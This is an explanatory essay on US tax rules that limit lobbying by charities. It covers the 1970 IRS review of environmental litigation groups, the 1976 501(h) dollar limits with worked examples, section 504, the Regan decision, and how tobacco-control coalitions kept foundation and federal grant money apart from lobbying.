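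David Brower founded Friends of the Earth in 1969, soon after he resigned as the Sierra Club's executive director. The new group operated as a social-welfare organization. Its donors could not deduct their gifts, so the IRS could not stop its lobbying by threatening to take the deduction away. It gave up cheap postage and had to compete for members with groups that offered a deduction. Like the Sierra Club, it used a separate foundation to collect deductible gifts for charitable work.

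Friends of the Earth handled elections through a separate group. In 1970 Marion Edey, from its Washington staff, founded the League of Conservation Voters, which rated members of Congress on their environmental records and campaigned for those it favored. Goetz and Brady call the League a "sister organization" of Friends of the Earth. They thought the League's campaigning ruled out even social-welfare status, because they read the rules of the time as barring such organizations from candidate campaigns altogether. Today's rule is less strict and allows such campaigning if it is not the organization's primary activity.

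A group that leaves political work to a sister organization has less control over that work but is also less answerable for it. The Sierra Club's political team can suspend a local chapter's political work if the chapter breaks the rules, and the club answers for whatever its PAC does. Friends of the Earth could cooperate with the League but had no such authority over it. If the League endorsed someone embarrassing, Friends of the Earth could truthfully say it hadn't made the choice.

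Former staff of Friends of the Earth also started the Environmental Policy Center, a Washington lobbying group, in 1971. A coalition of environmental groups paid part of its costs. Goetz and Brady point out that several charities could share a lobbyist whom none of them could safely have employed alone, because each charity's contribution could be too small to be "substantial." The groups had to share an agenda, since one lobbyist cannot put every group's bill first. The Center later added its own charity to receive deductible gifts.

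### Suing as a charity, and the review of 1970

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) kept their charity status and went to court. Lawsuits do not count as lobbying, so a charity could make them most of its work. This approach needed donors who would pay for lawyers and expert witnesses and wait for results. Philanthropy Daily cites the writer Walter Olson, who lists the Environmental Defense Fund among the groups the Ford Foundation helped start.

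For a few weeks in 1970, it looked as though suing might endanger a group's charity status as much as lobbying did. On October 9, the IRS announced that it had stopped issuing advance rulings on the charity status of groups that sued over environmental, consumer and other public issues while it carried out a study, which it expected to finish within 60 days. Goldsmith writes that the agency had previously treated these groups like any other charity. It now saw a "lack of standards or controls" for deciding which of them qualified.

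In the announcement, the IRS also said it could not yet judge whether donors could deduct gifts made during the study to groups that were already exempt. Donors had reason to take this seriously, since a similar announcement in 1966 had reportedly cost the Sierra Club $5,000 a week in gifts, according to *The Internal Revenue Code's Provisions Against Legislative Activity*, a student note in a New York University law journal.

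This time the agency partly backed down within six days. On October 15 it promised that donors who paid for a group's current operations under an existing ruling would be "fully protected." A new group without a ruling had no such protection. The agency still hoped that nobody would make major long-term commitments before the study ended. An established group could therefore raise money to continue its present cases, but it would have struggled to finance a case that might last five years.

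The courts also could not have helped quickly. A group that lost its status could pay income tax and sue for a refund, or a donor could contest a denied deduction. Either process might take years, and meanwhile the group would have great difficulty raising money.

The Environmental Law Reporter's *IRS Issues New Guidelines Applicable to Public Interest Law Firms* (1971) lists among the objectors Russell Train, chairman of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, and William Ruckelshaus, the incoming head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Numerous senators and representatives also objected, and a Senate subcommittee called hearings. On November 12, less than five weeks after announcing the study, the IRS ended it and published guidelines under which charities could continue to sue.

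It is unclear whether the IRS would have ruled against the groups if nobody had complained. But the groups had much better allies than the Sierra Club had in 1966, when the administration was backing the dams. Train also suggested limits to the IRS, including that lawsuits should not bring money to a group's contributors, and the commissioner, Randolph Thrower, called his help particularly useful. The agency could then address its own complaint that standards were missing without shutting the groups down.

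### The guidelines for public-interest litigation

The most important of the eight guidelines required a group's lawsuits to represent "a broad public interest rather than a private interest." Typical examples were class actions, suits to stop harmful conduct by government or business, and test cases in which the plaintiff had little money at stake. A charity would not normally represent one private party against another if the sums involved were large enough for the parties to hire their own lawyers, but it could still file a brief as a friend of the court.

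Thrower used the example of a lake to explain the difference. If six people own the land around a private lake and five of them sue the sixth over pollution, they have a financial interest and should pay for their own lawyer. If the lake has a public beach, the whole community has an interest in clean water and a charity may take the case. He said the IRS would not judge the merits of a cause, and he accepted that one charity might sue in support of fluoride in drinking water while another sued to oppose it.

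The guidelines also required a board or committee representative of the public interest to be responsible for the group's policies. Neither the group's employees, nor the lawyers who argued its cases, nor any organization that was not itself a charity could control that board. This seriously restricts paired organizations, because a social-welfare organization may work with a litigating charity but may not run it.

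The IRS also prohibited any arrangement that let donors deduct the cost of lawsuits that benefited them privately. If a homeowner whose well was being polluted by a factory gave a charity $50,000 on the understanding that it would sue the factory for her, she would in effect be deducting her own legal bill.

The remaining guidelines covered fees, professional ethics, avoiding confusion with private law firms, an annual report on the group's cases and the ordinary rules for charities. The IRS called the eight guidelines flexible and let a group argue that it did not need to follow all of them. When the IRS reissued the rules in 1992, it still required litigating charities to list their cases each year and explain how those cases served the public.

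Goldsmith thought the first guideline added little, because regulations already required charities to serve public interests. He also thought the IRS had misunderstood the role of public-interest lawyers, which is to present arguments that a court might not otherwise hear. The court then decides where the public interest lies.

The guideline was also hard to reconcile with the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that the Sierra Club lacked standing to challenge a resort development in California's Sequoia forest, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1972. In another case, the same appeals court denied standing to a conservation association that wanted to stop a salt company from filling part of San Francisco Bay, but granted it to plaintiffs who owned property on the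 bay or on lagoons connected to it. To get into court, a charity thus had to find someone with a private interest, while assuring the IRS that it was not there to serve private interests. The NRDC raised this problem when it asked for a ruling on its planned lawsuits.

Money was the other continuing difficulty. The IRS's *Litigation by IRC 501(c)(3) Organizations* describes rules from 1975 that barred public-interest law firms from charging their clients. A firm could keep fees that a court ordered the losing side to pay, but these could cover no more than half of its legal costs over five years. Gifts and grants had to cover the rest. A 1980 ruling gave more freedom to environmental charities that hired outside lawyers and sued in their own names. Their lawsuits had to be legal, consistent with public policy and reasonably related to a charitable purpose.

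### Did lawsuits achieve more than lobbying?

Goetz and Brady thought litigation was "far and away the most efficacious activity" of environmental groups in the decade before 1975. They counted 1,145 major environmental cases between May 1970 and October 1974. Citizen groups were the main plaintiffs in 24 percent of them, rising to 45 percent in the last ten months. Three organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund, the NRDC and the Sierra Club, brought a third of the citizen groups' cases. From these counts and the importance of the rulings the groups won, Goetz and Brady concluded that the limits on lobbying had reduced the influence of environmental charities very little.

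The groups sued often, but the numbers don't measure whether lawsuits did more than lobbying. Goetz and Brady admitted that they could not measure what lobbyists had achieved, because other powerful interests often wanted the same bills. The comparison is also unfair to lobbying because many of the best-known lawsuits enforced the National Environmental Policy Act or the Clean Air Act of 1970, and were possible only because Congress had passed those laws. A movement that wants a court to enforce a rule needs somebody to get the rule enacted first. Goetz and Brady expected lawsuits to yield fewer breakthroughs as groups used up the possibilities of existing statutes.

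They also found that the IRS had rarely enforced the lobbying limits against environmental groups, and they suspected that it paid most attention to large, conspicuous ones. Consistent with this, the New York University student note reports that a tax official said in 1966 that the agency would probably have left the Sierra Club alone if not for the advertisements. Light enforcement made operating as a charity look safer than the rules alone suggested, but a group that became famous could not count on that leniency.

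Environmental groups did not need charity status to sue. The Sierra Club was already a social-welfare organization when it brought one of the period's most important cases, in which a judge ruled that the Clean Air Act did not let states allow significant deterioration of air that was already clean. The Supreme Court divided equally on the case in 1973, which left the lower court's decision in place.

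## Choosing a legal limit for lobbying: the rules of 1976 to 1987

In 1976 Congress let most charities either stay under the substantial-part test, which had left the Sierra Club unsure how much lobbying it could do, or accept fixed dollar limits on their lobbying by making a 501(h) election. The Sierra Club had carried on as a social-welfare organization after its defeat, but the same law barred charities that lost their status for excessive lobbying from doing so.

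### Ten years of bills

Representative John Tunney of California made the first attempt at reform within weeks of the IRS letter to the Sierra Club. His bill would have stopped conservation organizations from losing their tax-exempt status for trying to influence legislation, as the Sierra Club reported in its July–August 1966 *Bulletin*. The bill did not pass, and histories of the reform tend to miss it. *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (Manny, 2012) credits Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky with the first move in Congress, but Cooper acted three years after Tunney.

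Cooper proposed in 1969 to let every charity lobby legislators without limit. He objected, as Michael McCloskey of the Sierra Club did, that tax law favored lobbying by businesses. But unlike McCloskey, he would have banned charities from appealing to the public about legislation.

Charities complained that the IRS enforced the vague test unevenly. More than 80 of them formed the Coalition of Concerned Charities in 1973, under Elvis Stahr, president of the National Audubon Society. In *Legislative Activity by Charitable Organizations*, a Senate speech on the new law, Muskie (1976) quoted Stahr's testimony that interpretations differed from one revenue agent to the next. Stahr also pointed out that a charity could lose its donors while it fought a revocation, and that winning would not repair the damage.

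Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine had been introducing reform bills since 1971. According to Muskie in *Defining Permitted Legislative Activity by Tax-Exempt Organizations*, the sponsors of his 1973 bill included Tunney, by then a senator, and Lee Metcalf, who had tried to rescue the Sierra Club with a private bill.

The main disputes were over how much charities could spend on lobbying and how far they could appeal to the public. A 1972 House bill would have let a charity spend 20 percent of its budget on lobbying, including 5 percent on grassroots lobbying. The Treasury calculated that this would permit at least $1.5 billion of grassroots lobbying, and it feared that charities would build up "slush funds." The next version therefore lowered the percentage as a charity's budget grew. Charities objected to that version because it tightly restricted contact with their own members.

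Representative Barber Conable of New York introduced a bill that exempted most messages to members, withdrew it after a committee rewrote it, and tried again in 1975. His proposal passed as part of the Tax Reform Act of 1976. Lawyers who had studied an earlier draft called it "a compromise on a compromise on a compromise on a compromise." Manny found no stated reason for the percentages Congress chose, and bargaining is probably the only explanation for them.

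### The dollar limits

The limit depends on a charity's exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what it spends on its charitable work, including administration and the lobbying itself. Most capital spending and some fundraising costs do not count. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* sets out the scale, which gives these results for a charity that spends $2 million a year:

| Exempt-purpose spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance for a $2 million charity |
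|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | | $250,000 |

No more than a quarter of the total, or $62,500 for this charity, may go to grassroots lobbying, such as newspaper advertisements. The charity could spend the whole $250,000 on talking to legislators.

The allowance stops growing at $1 million. For a charity with exempt-purpose spending of E, where E is more than $1.5 million, the cap takes effect when:

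$225,000 + 0.05 × (E − $1,500,000) = $1,000,000

This gives E = $17 million. A charity of that size may spend just under 6 percent of its budget on lobbying, while one with a $100 million budget may spend only 1 percent. The cap is still $1 million, although prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976.

Congress also anticipated that a large charity might split up to escape the cap. A $17 million charity could otherwise become 34 charities of $500,000, each with a $100,000 allowance, and more than triple the total it may spend on lobbying. The statute prevents this by treating affiliated charities as one if any of them has made the election. Charities are affiliated if one must follow another's decisions on legislation, or if one has enough votes on the other's board to control those decisions.

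Congress defined which expenses count toward a group's budget, settling a dispute that could decide a case under the old test. The U.S. Court of Claims (1974) had faced that dispute in *Haswell*, a case about an association of railroad passengers. The government left out most administrative costs and calculated that lobbying made up 76.1 percent of the association's expenses in 1967. The court included those costs, and none of its figures exceeded 20.5 percent.

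Since the limits apply only to spending, volunteers can lobby while using almost none of the charity's allowance. Under the substantial-part test, their hours might count heavily against the charity.

Several kinds of work also don't count as lobbying. A charity may publish nonpartisan research on a bill, give technical advice if a legislative committee asks for it in writing, and tell its members about legislation that directly concerns them. If it urges those members to write to Congress, the cost counts as direct lobbying, which has the larger allowance, but the cost of urging them to get their neighbors to write counts as grassroots lobbying.

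That distinction gave charities an incentive to call everyone on a mailing list a member, so Congress limited the exception to genuine members. Laughlin (1977), in *Lobbying by Public Charities*, a guide to the new law, explains that a member needs more than a nominal connection with the charity and should have actively expressed a wish to join.

### What happens when a charity spends too much

A charity that goes over either limit in a year owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess. If it exceeds both, it pays on whichever excess is larger. For example, if the $2 million charity spends $200,000 on lobbying, including $100,000 on appeals to the public, it is within its overall limit but $37,500 over the grassroots limit, so it owes $9,375.

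The charity loses its charitable status only if its lobbying over four years averages more than 150 percent of a limit. If its budget stays steady, its overall limits for four years add up to $1 million, so it can spend up to $1.5 million in that time and keep its status. It might spend $250,000 on direct lobbying in each of three ordinary years and $600,000 in the year of a crucial bill, for a total of $1.35 million. It would owe $87,500 in tax for the expensive year, but its donors could still deduct their gifts. If it spent $600,000 in a second of those four years, it would lose its status.

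Both penalties are automatic, according to Laughlin, so the IRS has no discretion over whether to impose them. A charity can therefore work out the consequences of a campaign before starting it.

### The Grand Canyon advertisements under the 1976 limits

The Sierra Club's June 1966 advertisements would have fallen well within these limits. The club said they cost less than 1 percent of its budget. If its exempt-purpose spending had been $1.5 million, about the same as its 1965 revenue, it could have spent $225,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $56,250 on appeals to the public. One percent of $1.5 million is $15,000, so the club could have run at least three such campaigns a year without exceeding the limit on public appeals.

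The advertisements would have fit within the grassroots allowance even if an examiner had left out the club's books and trips and counted only $500,000 of spending. The allowance would then have been $25,000, more than the advertisements cost. Any charity that spends less than $25 million a year could put 1 percent of that into advertisements like these.

The IRS's case went beyond the advertisements. The Capital Research Center notes that the IRS examined the club's activities and finances before its December 1966 finding. That finding covered the club's campaigns on both the dams and the redwoods. Under the 1976 limits, the club would also have had to count as lobbying spending part of the salaries of staff who testified or prepared testimony, and the cost of the *Bulletin* pages that urged members to write to Congress.

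The club probably would have stayed within $225,000, though nobody published a total for that work to confirm it. That sum is 15 percent of $1.5 million, not far below the share of spending that the court in *Haswell* attributed to lobbying. The association in that case hired a Washington lobbying firm within three weeks of its incorporation, while the Sierra Club also ran wilderness trips and a publishing business.

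If the club had overspent on lobbying in 1966 under these rules, it would have owed a tax on the excess, but it would not have lost its status over a single year unless the excess was enormous. The IRS would have had little reason to warn donors about their deductions the day after an advertisement appeared.

### Why few charities choose the dollar limits

A charity makes the election by filing a short form, Form 5768. According to Fei and Gorovitz, the election applies from the start of the tax year in which the charity files. A charity whose tax year ends in December could lobby heavily against a bill in October, realize in November that it might have crossed the "substantial" line, and still put the whole year under the dollar limits by filing before the year ends. A charity that changes its mind can return to the old test only from the start of a later tax year.

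Churches and private foundations cannot make the election. Churches had asked Congress to leave them out. Congress also added a statement that the new law neither approved nor disapproved of *Christian Echoes*, the 1972 decision against Billy James Hargis's ministry.

Manny reported in 2012 that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had made the election. That figure overstates their carelessness, because many never lobby and have nothing to gain from the election. Charities that elect must also report their spending on lobbying, including grassroots lobbying, on their annual returns, and some would rather not keep such records.

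Ignorance of the law also matters, and Fei and Gorovitz think many charities misunderstand what it allows. In a survey begun in 2000 of more than 1,700 nonprofits, respondents named federal law, lack of money and lack of expertise among the biggest barriers to their public policy work.

A very large charity can sensibly keep the vague substantial-part test. If it has a $100 million budget and spends $3 million on lobbying, it spends three times the election's $1 million cap. Under the substantial-part test, the same spending is 3 percent of its budget, which is probably safe, although no court has guaranteed that. A charity with a budget of a few million dollars has no such reason to accept the uncertainty. If it lobbies at all, the election usually lets it lobby more than a cautious lawyer would allow under the substantial-part test.

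### No second chance as a 501(c)(4)

Section 504 of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress also enacted in 1976, permanently bars a charity that loses its status because of excessive lobbying from qualifying as a 501(c)(4) social-welfare organization. The Sierra Club therefore could not make its 1968 move today.

Congress was worried that charities would spend tax-deductible endowments on lobbying. Without section 504, a charity could collect $50 million in deductible gifts, deliberately lobby until the IRS revoked its status, and then become a social-welfare organization and spend the whole fund on lobbying. The Sierra Club had no fund that large, but section 504 makes no exception for charities with small endowments or honest motives.

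An organization that loses its status would have to find another exemption or pay tax on its income. Laughlin thought it could eventually requalify as a charity. The people who ran it can also found a new social-welfare organization, but they may not be able to move the old organization's money into it. Section 504 directs the Treasury to write rules against avoidance, including rules on transfers of a charity's assets to another organization controlled by the same people.

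In 1987 a House subcommittee concluded that the threat of revocation frightened careful charities away from legal lobbying but did little to deter those willing to break the rules. Congress responded that December by extending section 504 to charities that lose their status for taking sides in elections. It also added taxes on the forbidden spending, including the 10 percent tax on a charity's campaign spending.

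If a charity under the substantial-part test loses its status for lobbying, it now owes 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing the charity would probably lose its status as a result, personally owe another 5 percent. They do not owe this tax if they did not act willfully and had reasonable cause. Each manager who owes it is liable for the full amount if the others do not pay.

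Neither 5 percent tax applies to a charity that has made the 501(h) election. Suppose two charities with $2 million budgets each spend $500,000 on direct lobbying in one year, and only one has made the election. That charity owes $62,500, which is 25 percent of the $250,000 it spent over its limit, and it keeps its tax-exempt status if it lobbied modestly in other years. If the IRS decides that the other charity's lobbying was substantial, that charity owes only $25,000, and its managers may owe another $25,000. But its donors can no longer deduct their gifts, and section 504 bars it from becoming a social-welfare organization.

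### Why the courts let the limits stand

Taxation With Representation, a small tax-policy group, spent much of the 1970s trying to get the courts to strike down the lobbying limit. As a social-welfare organization, it wanted charitable status so that its donors could deduct gifts that paid for lobbying. It first sued for a refund of $378.29 in unemployment tax, from which charities were exempt, but the Fourth Circuit ruled against it in *Taxation with Representation v. United States of America* (1978).

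For some years its supporters had run two organizations, a charity that published a journal and went to court, and a social-welfare organization that lobbied. They then formed a single organization to do both jobs and applied for charitable status. The IRS refused because the new group planned to do substantial lobbying. A federal appeals court ruled for the group because Congress allowed donors to deduct gifts to veterans' organizations, which could lobby without limit.

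In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by groups that receive deductible gifts. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion treated tax exemption and deductibility as subsidies. If a donor deducts a gift and the recipient spends it on lobbying, other taxpayers have in effect paid for part of that lobbying. Rehnquist reasoned that the First Amendment protects a group's right to lobby but does not require Congress to help pay for it.

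The veterans' exception did not change this. Congress may decide which causes to subsidize, and the Court thought rewarding veterans for their service was a legitimate reason. Rehnquist said the case would be different if Congress had designed the subsidy to suppress particular ideas. Sheldon Cohen, who had been Commissioner of Internal Revenue when the agency sent its letter to the Sierra Club, filed a brief on the government's side for the Veterans of Foreign Wars.

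The ruling still left a problem. If a charity with a $2 million budget spends $600,000 on lobbying and the rest on research and education, a refusal to subsidize lobbying explains why donors should not deduct the $600,000, but not why they should also lose the deduction for the other $1.4 million.

Justice Harry Blackmun took up this problem in a separate opinion, which Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall joined. He thought that the limit on charities, taken alone, would be unconstitutional because it punished a group for lobbying by removing the tax benefit from everything else it did. In his view, the law was constitutional because a charity could set up a social-welfare affiliate. The affiliate could do the $600,000 of lobbying while donors continued to deduct their gifts for the remaining $1.4 million of work.

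For that reason Blackmun insisted that the charity must be able to control what its affiliate says. A charity whose own lobbying is restricted gains little from an affiliate it can't control. He thought the law would become unconstitutional if the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, or to stop the affiliate from lobbying openly on the charity's behalf. This does not conflict with the IRS's 1970 guidelines for charities that sue, which restrict a social-welfare organization's control over the charity.

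Only three justices signed his opinion, so it does not bind other courts. But Rehnquist also pointed to the two-organization structure as a way for the group to keep deductible gifts for its other work. He said the IRS apparently required only separate incorporation and records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying, which he did not consider a heavy burden.

### When to create the second organization

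Neither opinion discussed section 504, which limits what a charity can do after the IRS revokes its status for excessive lobbying. The charity can no longer become a social-welfare organization, and it may have trouble moving its assets to a new one. A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limit therefore has to set up a social-welfare affiliate while it is still in good standing, and leave the excess lobbying to the affiliate.

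In 1968 the Sierra Club's reserve charity, the Sierra Club Foundation, was enough because the club itself could become the lobbying organization. Under today's law the Foundation would still be useful, but the club would also have to hand its lobbying to a separate social-welfare organization. The club failed to do this with Trustees for Conservation in 1966.

Many charities do not need a second organization yet. One with a $2 million budget that expects to spend $150,000 a year on lobbying legislators and $30,000 on public appeals can make the election and keep good records. If it also set up a social-welfare organization, it would need a second board and a second set of accounts, and would have to raise money that donors cannot deduct. A second organization makes more sense if the charity expects to spend more than $250,000 on lobbying year after year, or wants to support candidates, which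 it may not do itself.

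## Keeping grant money apart from lobbying: tobacco control

A charity can be well under its lobbying limit and still have no money to lobby with, because its grants don't allow it. Tobacco-control groups faced this problem on a large scale in the 1990s. A private foundation and the federal government paid for much of their work, and the cigarette companies had good reason to check how the groups spent the money.

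### SmokeLess States and its matching money

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a private health foundation, began funding tobacco control in 1991. The foundation's largest tobacco program, SmokeLess States, ran from 1993 to 2004 and supported coalitions in nearly every state. Estimates of the program's spending range from about $88 million to $104 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft review for a grantmaker.

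The early grants paid for policy work, education and help with quitting, but from 2000 the coalitions had to work only on policy. The foundation offered up to $44 million for this phase, according to the conference abstract *SmokeLess States*. The foundation wanted smoke-free workplaces and restaurants, higher cigarette taxes, and insurance coverage for people trying to quit. Most of these goals needed new laws, and a penalty tax effectively barred the foundation from paying anyone to lobby for them.

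The foundation solved this by requiring each coalition to find matching money elsewhere. A coalition could use the grant to study cigarette taxes and explain the findings to the public, but it had to use other funds to pay staff for time spent asking legislators to vote for a tax bill. Much of those other funds came from the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association, according to a chapter summary that Vocalek reposted on an e-cigarette forum under the title *The SmokeLess States Program*.

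The foundation kept the arrangement in a later program, Tobacco Policy Change. Applicants for more than $50,000 had to match the grant dollar for dollar in cash, according to PHENND's *Tobacco Policy Change Grant*. Marjorie Paloma, the program's officer, said in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Leveraging Policy Advocacy Skills to Tackle the Nation's Toughest Health Challenges* (2012) that the matching money also brought in new funders and let project directors respond quickly when a campaign changed.

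Matching does not resolve Goetz and Brady's objection that money is interchangeable. A Philip Morris executive made the same point about federal grants for tobacco control in a 1993 draft briefing. He wrote that once a grant covered a group's salaries and overhead, the group could spend all its own money on fighting the industry.

Thirty-five of the states in the program raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51.3 cents a pack. It is hard to know how many would have done so without it. Smoking had been falling since the 1960s, other groups were working for the same laws, and Open Philanthropy's reviewer complained that the foundation's evaluations made strong claims with little supporting evidence. The coalitions also tended to fade once the grants ended, so the matching requirement had not given them a lasting source of income.

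### A foundation grant in the accounts

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was stricter than tax law required. Paloma said the foundation's guidelines prohibited any direct or indirect lobbying. Under tax law, a private foundation may give money to a charity that lobbies, and the charity may spend that money on lobbying as long as the foundation has not earmarked it for that purpose. Fei and Gorovitz describe two ways to meet this condition.

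The simpler way is a general-support grant, which leaves all spending decisions to the charity. Suppose a foundation gives $300,000 to a charity that spends $2 million a year and has made the 501(h) election. The charity records the gift as unrestricted income. Its director later decides to spend $120,000 of it lobbying state legislators for a cigarette tax.

The foundation owes no tax on the $120,000. The charity counts that sum toward its own $250,000 lobbying limit and keeps time sheets and receipts to support the figure. It may tell the foundation afterward exactly how it used the money. Even if the charity had spent the whole grant on lobbying, the foundation would owe nothing, but the charity would have exceeded its limit by $50,000 and owed tax on the excess.

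The result changes if the foundation gives $120,000 on the understanding that the charity will use it to lobby for the tax. An oral agreement is enough to earmark the grant. The foundation would owe $24,000, and a further $120,000 if it failed to correct the expenditure. Managers who knowingly agreed to the grant could personally owe 5 percent of it, or $6,000.

Many charities misread a standard phrase in these grant agreements. If a general support grant is "not earmarked" for lobbying, the foundation does not require the charity to spend the money on lobbying, but the charity still may. A foundation can forbid lobbying, but that gives the foundation no extra protection and makes the grant less useful.

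The other way is to fund a specific project, giving no more than its non-lobbying work costs. Suppose a campaign for smoke-free workplaces will cost $400,000, including $120,000 for lobbying. One foundation may give up to $280,000, but it must first see the project's budget and have reasonable grounds to rely on it.

Two foundations could pay for the entire project by giving $200,000 each. Some of their money would inevitably go to lobbying, but both grants would be lawful because neither exceeds $280,000. One foundation could not safely give the whole $400,000. Under the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's stricter rule, the coalition would have to raise $120,000 from other sources.

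Fei and Gorovitz find that foundations seldom use either method. To give general support, a foundation has to trust a charity it may not know well. To fund a specific project, the foundation's staff must examine the project's budget, and many foundations lack the expertise or prefer not to try.

An individual donor who gives a charity $10,000 specifically for lobbying cannot deduct the gift. She normally can deduct it if she gives it for the charity's general work, and the charity may still spend some of it on lobbying. Charities can usually spend interest and other earned income on lobbying too, since no donor has restricted it.

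### The cancer and tobacco pairs

Unrestricted money doesn't help a charity lobby more once it has reached its lobbying limit. In 1996 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation joined the American Cancer Society and other health groups to launch the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, now the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The foundation gave it $84 million over 11 years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*.

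The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* reported that for several years around 2000, the foundation supplied about $10 million of the Campaign's $15 million annual budget. The other $5 million or so came from other sources. Under the 501(h) election, a charity that spends $15 million a year may spend up to $900,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $225,000 on appeals to the public. If most of the other gifts were unrestricted, the Campaign would have reached this legal limit long before it used up the money it had available for lobbying.

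The Campaign has a social-welfare affiliate, the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund, for lobbying beyond that limit. Foundations cannot use either method above to support the affiliate's lobbying, because both apply only to grants to charities. The Action Fund therefore has to find other donors who are willing to give without the deduction.

The American Cancer Society has the same problem on a larger scale. It spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the 501(h) election would cap its lobbying at $1 million. In 2001 it set up a social-welfare affiliate, the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, which lobbies for cancer research money and tobacco laws but does not endorse candidates. If the Society gives its affiliate money for lobbying, the gift counts toward the Society's lobbying limit.

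Smaller groups had paired a lobbying organization with a charity long before that. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights lobbies for smoke-free laws, and its sister charity, the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, does educational work. *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking* (Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg, 2021) traces the pair back more than 40 years.

### ASSIST and its conditions

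Government grants brought stricter conditions and much less privacy. The National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, ran the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) with the American Cancer Society in 17 states from 1991 to 1999. State health departments held the contracts and passed some of the money to local coalitions, which pressed for smoke-free buildings, higher tobacco taxes, and limits on advertising and sales to minors.

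A charity in one of these coalitions might keep money from several sources in one bank account, and each source had its own rules.

| Source of a charity's money | Lobby Congress? | Lobby a state legislature? | Lobby a city council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Wood Johnson Foundation grant | No | No | No |
| ASSIST money under the original 1991 contracts | No | No | Yes |
| ASSIST money under the extension contracts of October 1998 | No | No | No |
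| Unrestricted private gifts | Yes, within its limit | Yes, within its limit | Yes, within its limit |

State health departments were under different rules and could use ASSIST money to lobby their own legislatures until Congress tightened the law for the 1997 fiscal year. The National Cancer Institute gave the states written guidance and training, but some staff were so worried about lobbying that they avoided lawful work, such as speaking in favor of a policy before anyone had introduced a bill.

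### The records requests

The cigarette companies used public-records laws to find out what ASSIST was planning. A firm working for Philip Morris sent at least one request to each of the 17 ASSIST states, according to *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, a chapter by White, Bero and colleagues in the National Cancer Institute's history of the program. TobaccoTactics' *Freedom of Information Requests* quotes the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying organization, calling such requests its "most useful means of gathering information about our opposition."

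The requests took a lot of staff time. Washington's health department spent about 360 hours supplying more than 5,000 pages. Colorado's department handed over 6,000 pages and copied thousands more that the industry's lawyers never collected. Its former prevention director, Walter Young, put the cost of staff time at $50,000 to $60,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Weapon*. Massachusetts hired a half-time attorney to handle its requests.

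A private charity does not normally have to answer public-records requests, although opponents in a lawsuit can subpoena its papers, as has happened to some AI safety groups. The Coalition for a Tobacco-Free Colorado lost this protection by keeping its files in the health department's office, where state employees did its clerical work. When a request for the files arrived in 1994, the coalition moved them out the next day. The Tobacco Institute's local lawyers sued and won because state employees had been able to access the files.

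The papers included the coalition's application for a SmokeLess States grant to run a public education campaign about tobacco in the fall of 1994, just before Coloradans voted on raising the cigarette tax from 20 to 70 cents a pack. A campaign that took no position on the tax would not normally count as lobbying, but the industry's lawyers could use the timing to argue that this one did.

In July 1994 a Washington law firm warned the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation that the education campaign could have "adverse tax consequences for the foundation." A few days later, a Colorado lawyer told media outlets and advertising firms that they might not recover money they spent on the coalition's advertisements, and threatened to complain to the IRS. These private lawyers tried to frighten a funder before any agency had acted, whereas in 1966 the IRS itself had put gifts to the Sierra Club in doubt.

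### What the complaints found

*Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control* (Bialous, Fox and Glantz, 2001) reports that the industry filed formal complaints of illegal lobbying against 4 of the 17 ASSIST states. These were apparently Colorado, Minnesota, Washington and Maine, whose cases White and colleagues describe in detail. Congress also asked for a federal audit.

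| Case | Charges that failed | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 1994–95 | A federal lawsuit alleging constitutional violations, and most of a complaint against the health department | Three minor violations by the department; campaign contributions worth less than $100 that the tax campaign had not reported |
| Minnesota, 1995–96 | Complaints against 15 of 16 groups | One group had not disclosed $40 spent on an appeal to contact legislators |
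| Washington, 1995–99 | The charge that the health department had improperly spent public money on lobbying | The department had not reported its funding of four programs; it paid a $2,500 penalty |
| Maine, 1997 | All charges | None |
| Federal audit, 1996–97 | Six of eight activities examined | A $1,470 advertisement in New Jersey for a ban on smoking in casinos; one activity was still under review |

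Auditors from the National Cancer Institute later decided that the New Jersey advertisement was a proper expense. The Institute ran ASSIST, so their decision was less independent than the original finding.

In Colorado, the health department's first two violations were mentioning the proposed tax in an ASSIST newsletter and preparing a conference presentation about it that was never delivered. The third involved the annual dues it paid to the coalition, a charity. Some of that public money supported the Fair Share for Health Committee, the separate social-welfare organization campaigning for the tax on the ballot.

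The detailed account of the Colorado case comes from Young, who was one of the accused. The National Cancer Institute (2020) cautions that its history, apart from the analysis of industry documents, is largely the subjective view of people who worked on ASSIST. The Tobacco Institute described the outcome more harshly, reporting that a judge had found the department guilty of using public funds to support the tax campaign. The two accounts differ mainly on how much the violations mattered, and the sums involved support Young's.

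The dismissals in Minnesota are weaker evidence of the groups' innocence than their number suggests. Tom Briant, a lawyer working for the tobacco companies, told his clients that the state's ethics board had dismissed the complaints because the groups' lobbying was too small to require reporting. Some of the groups had probably lobbied, but not enough to break the disclosure law.

### What the industry wanted

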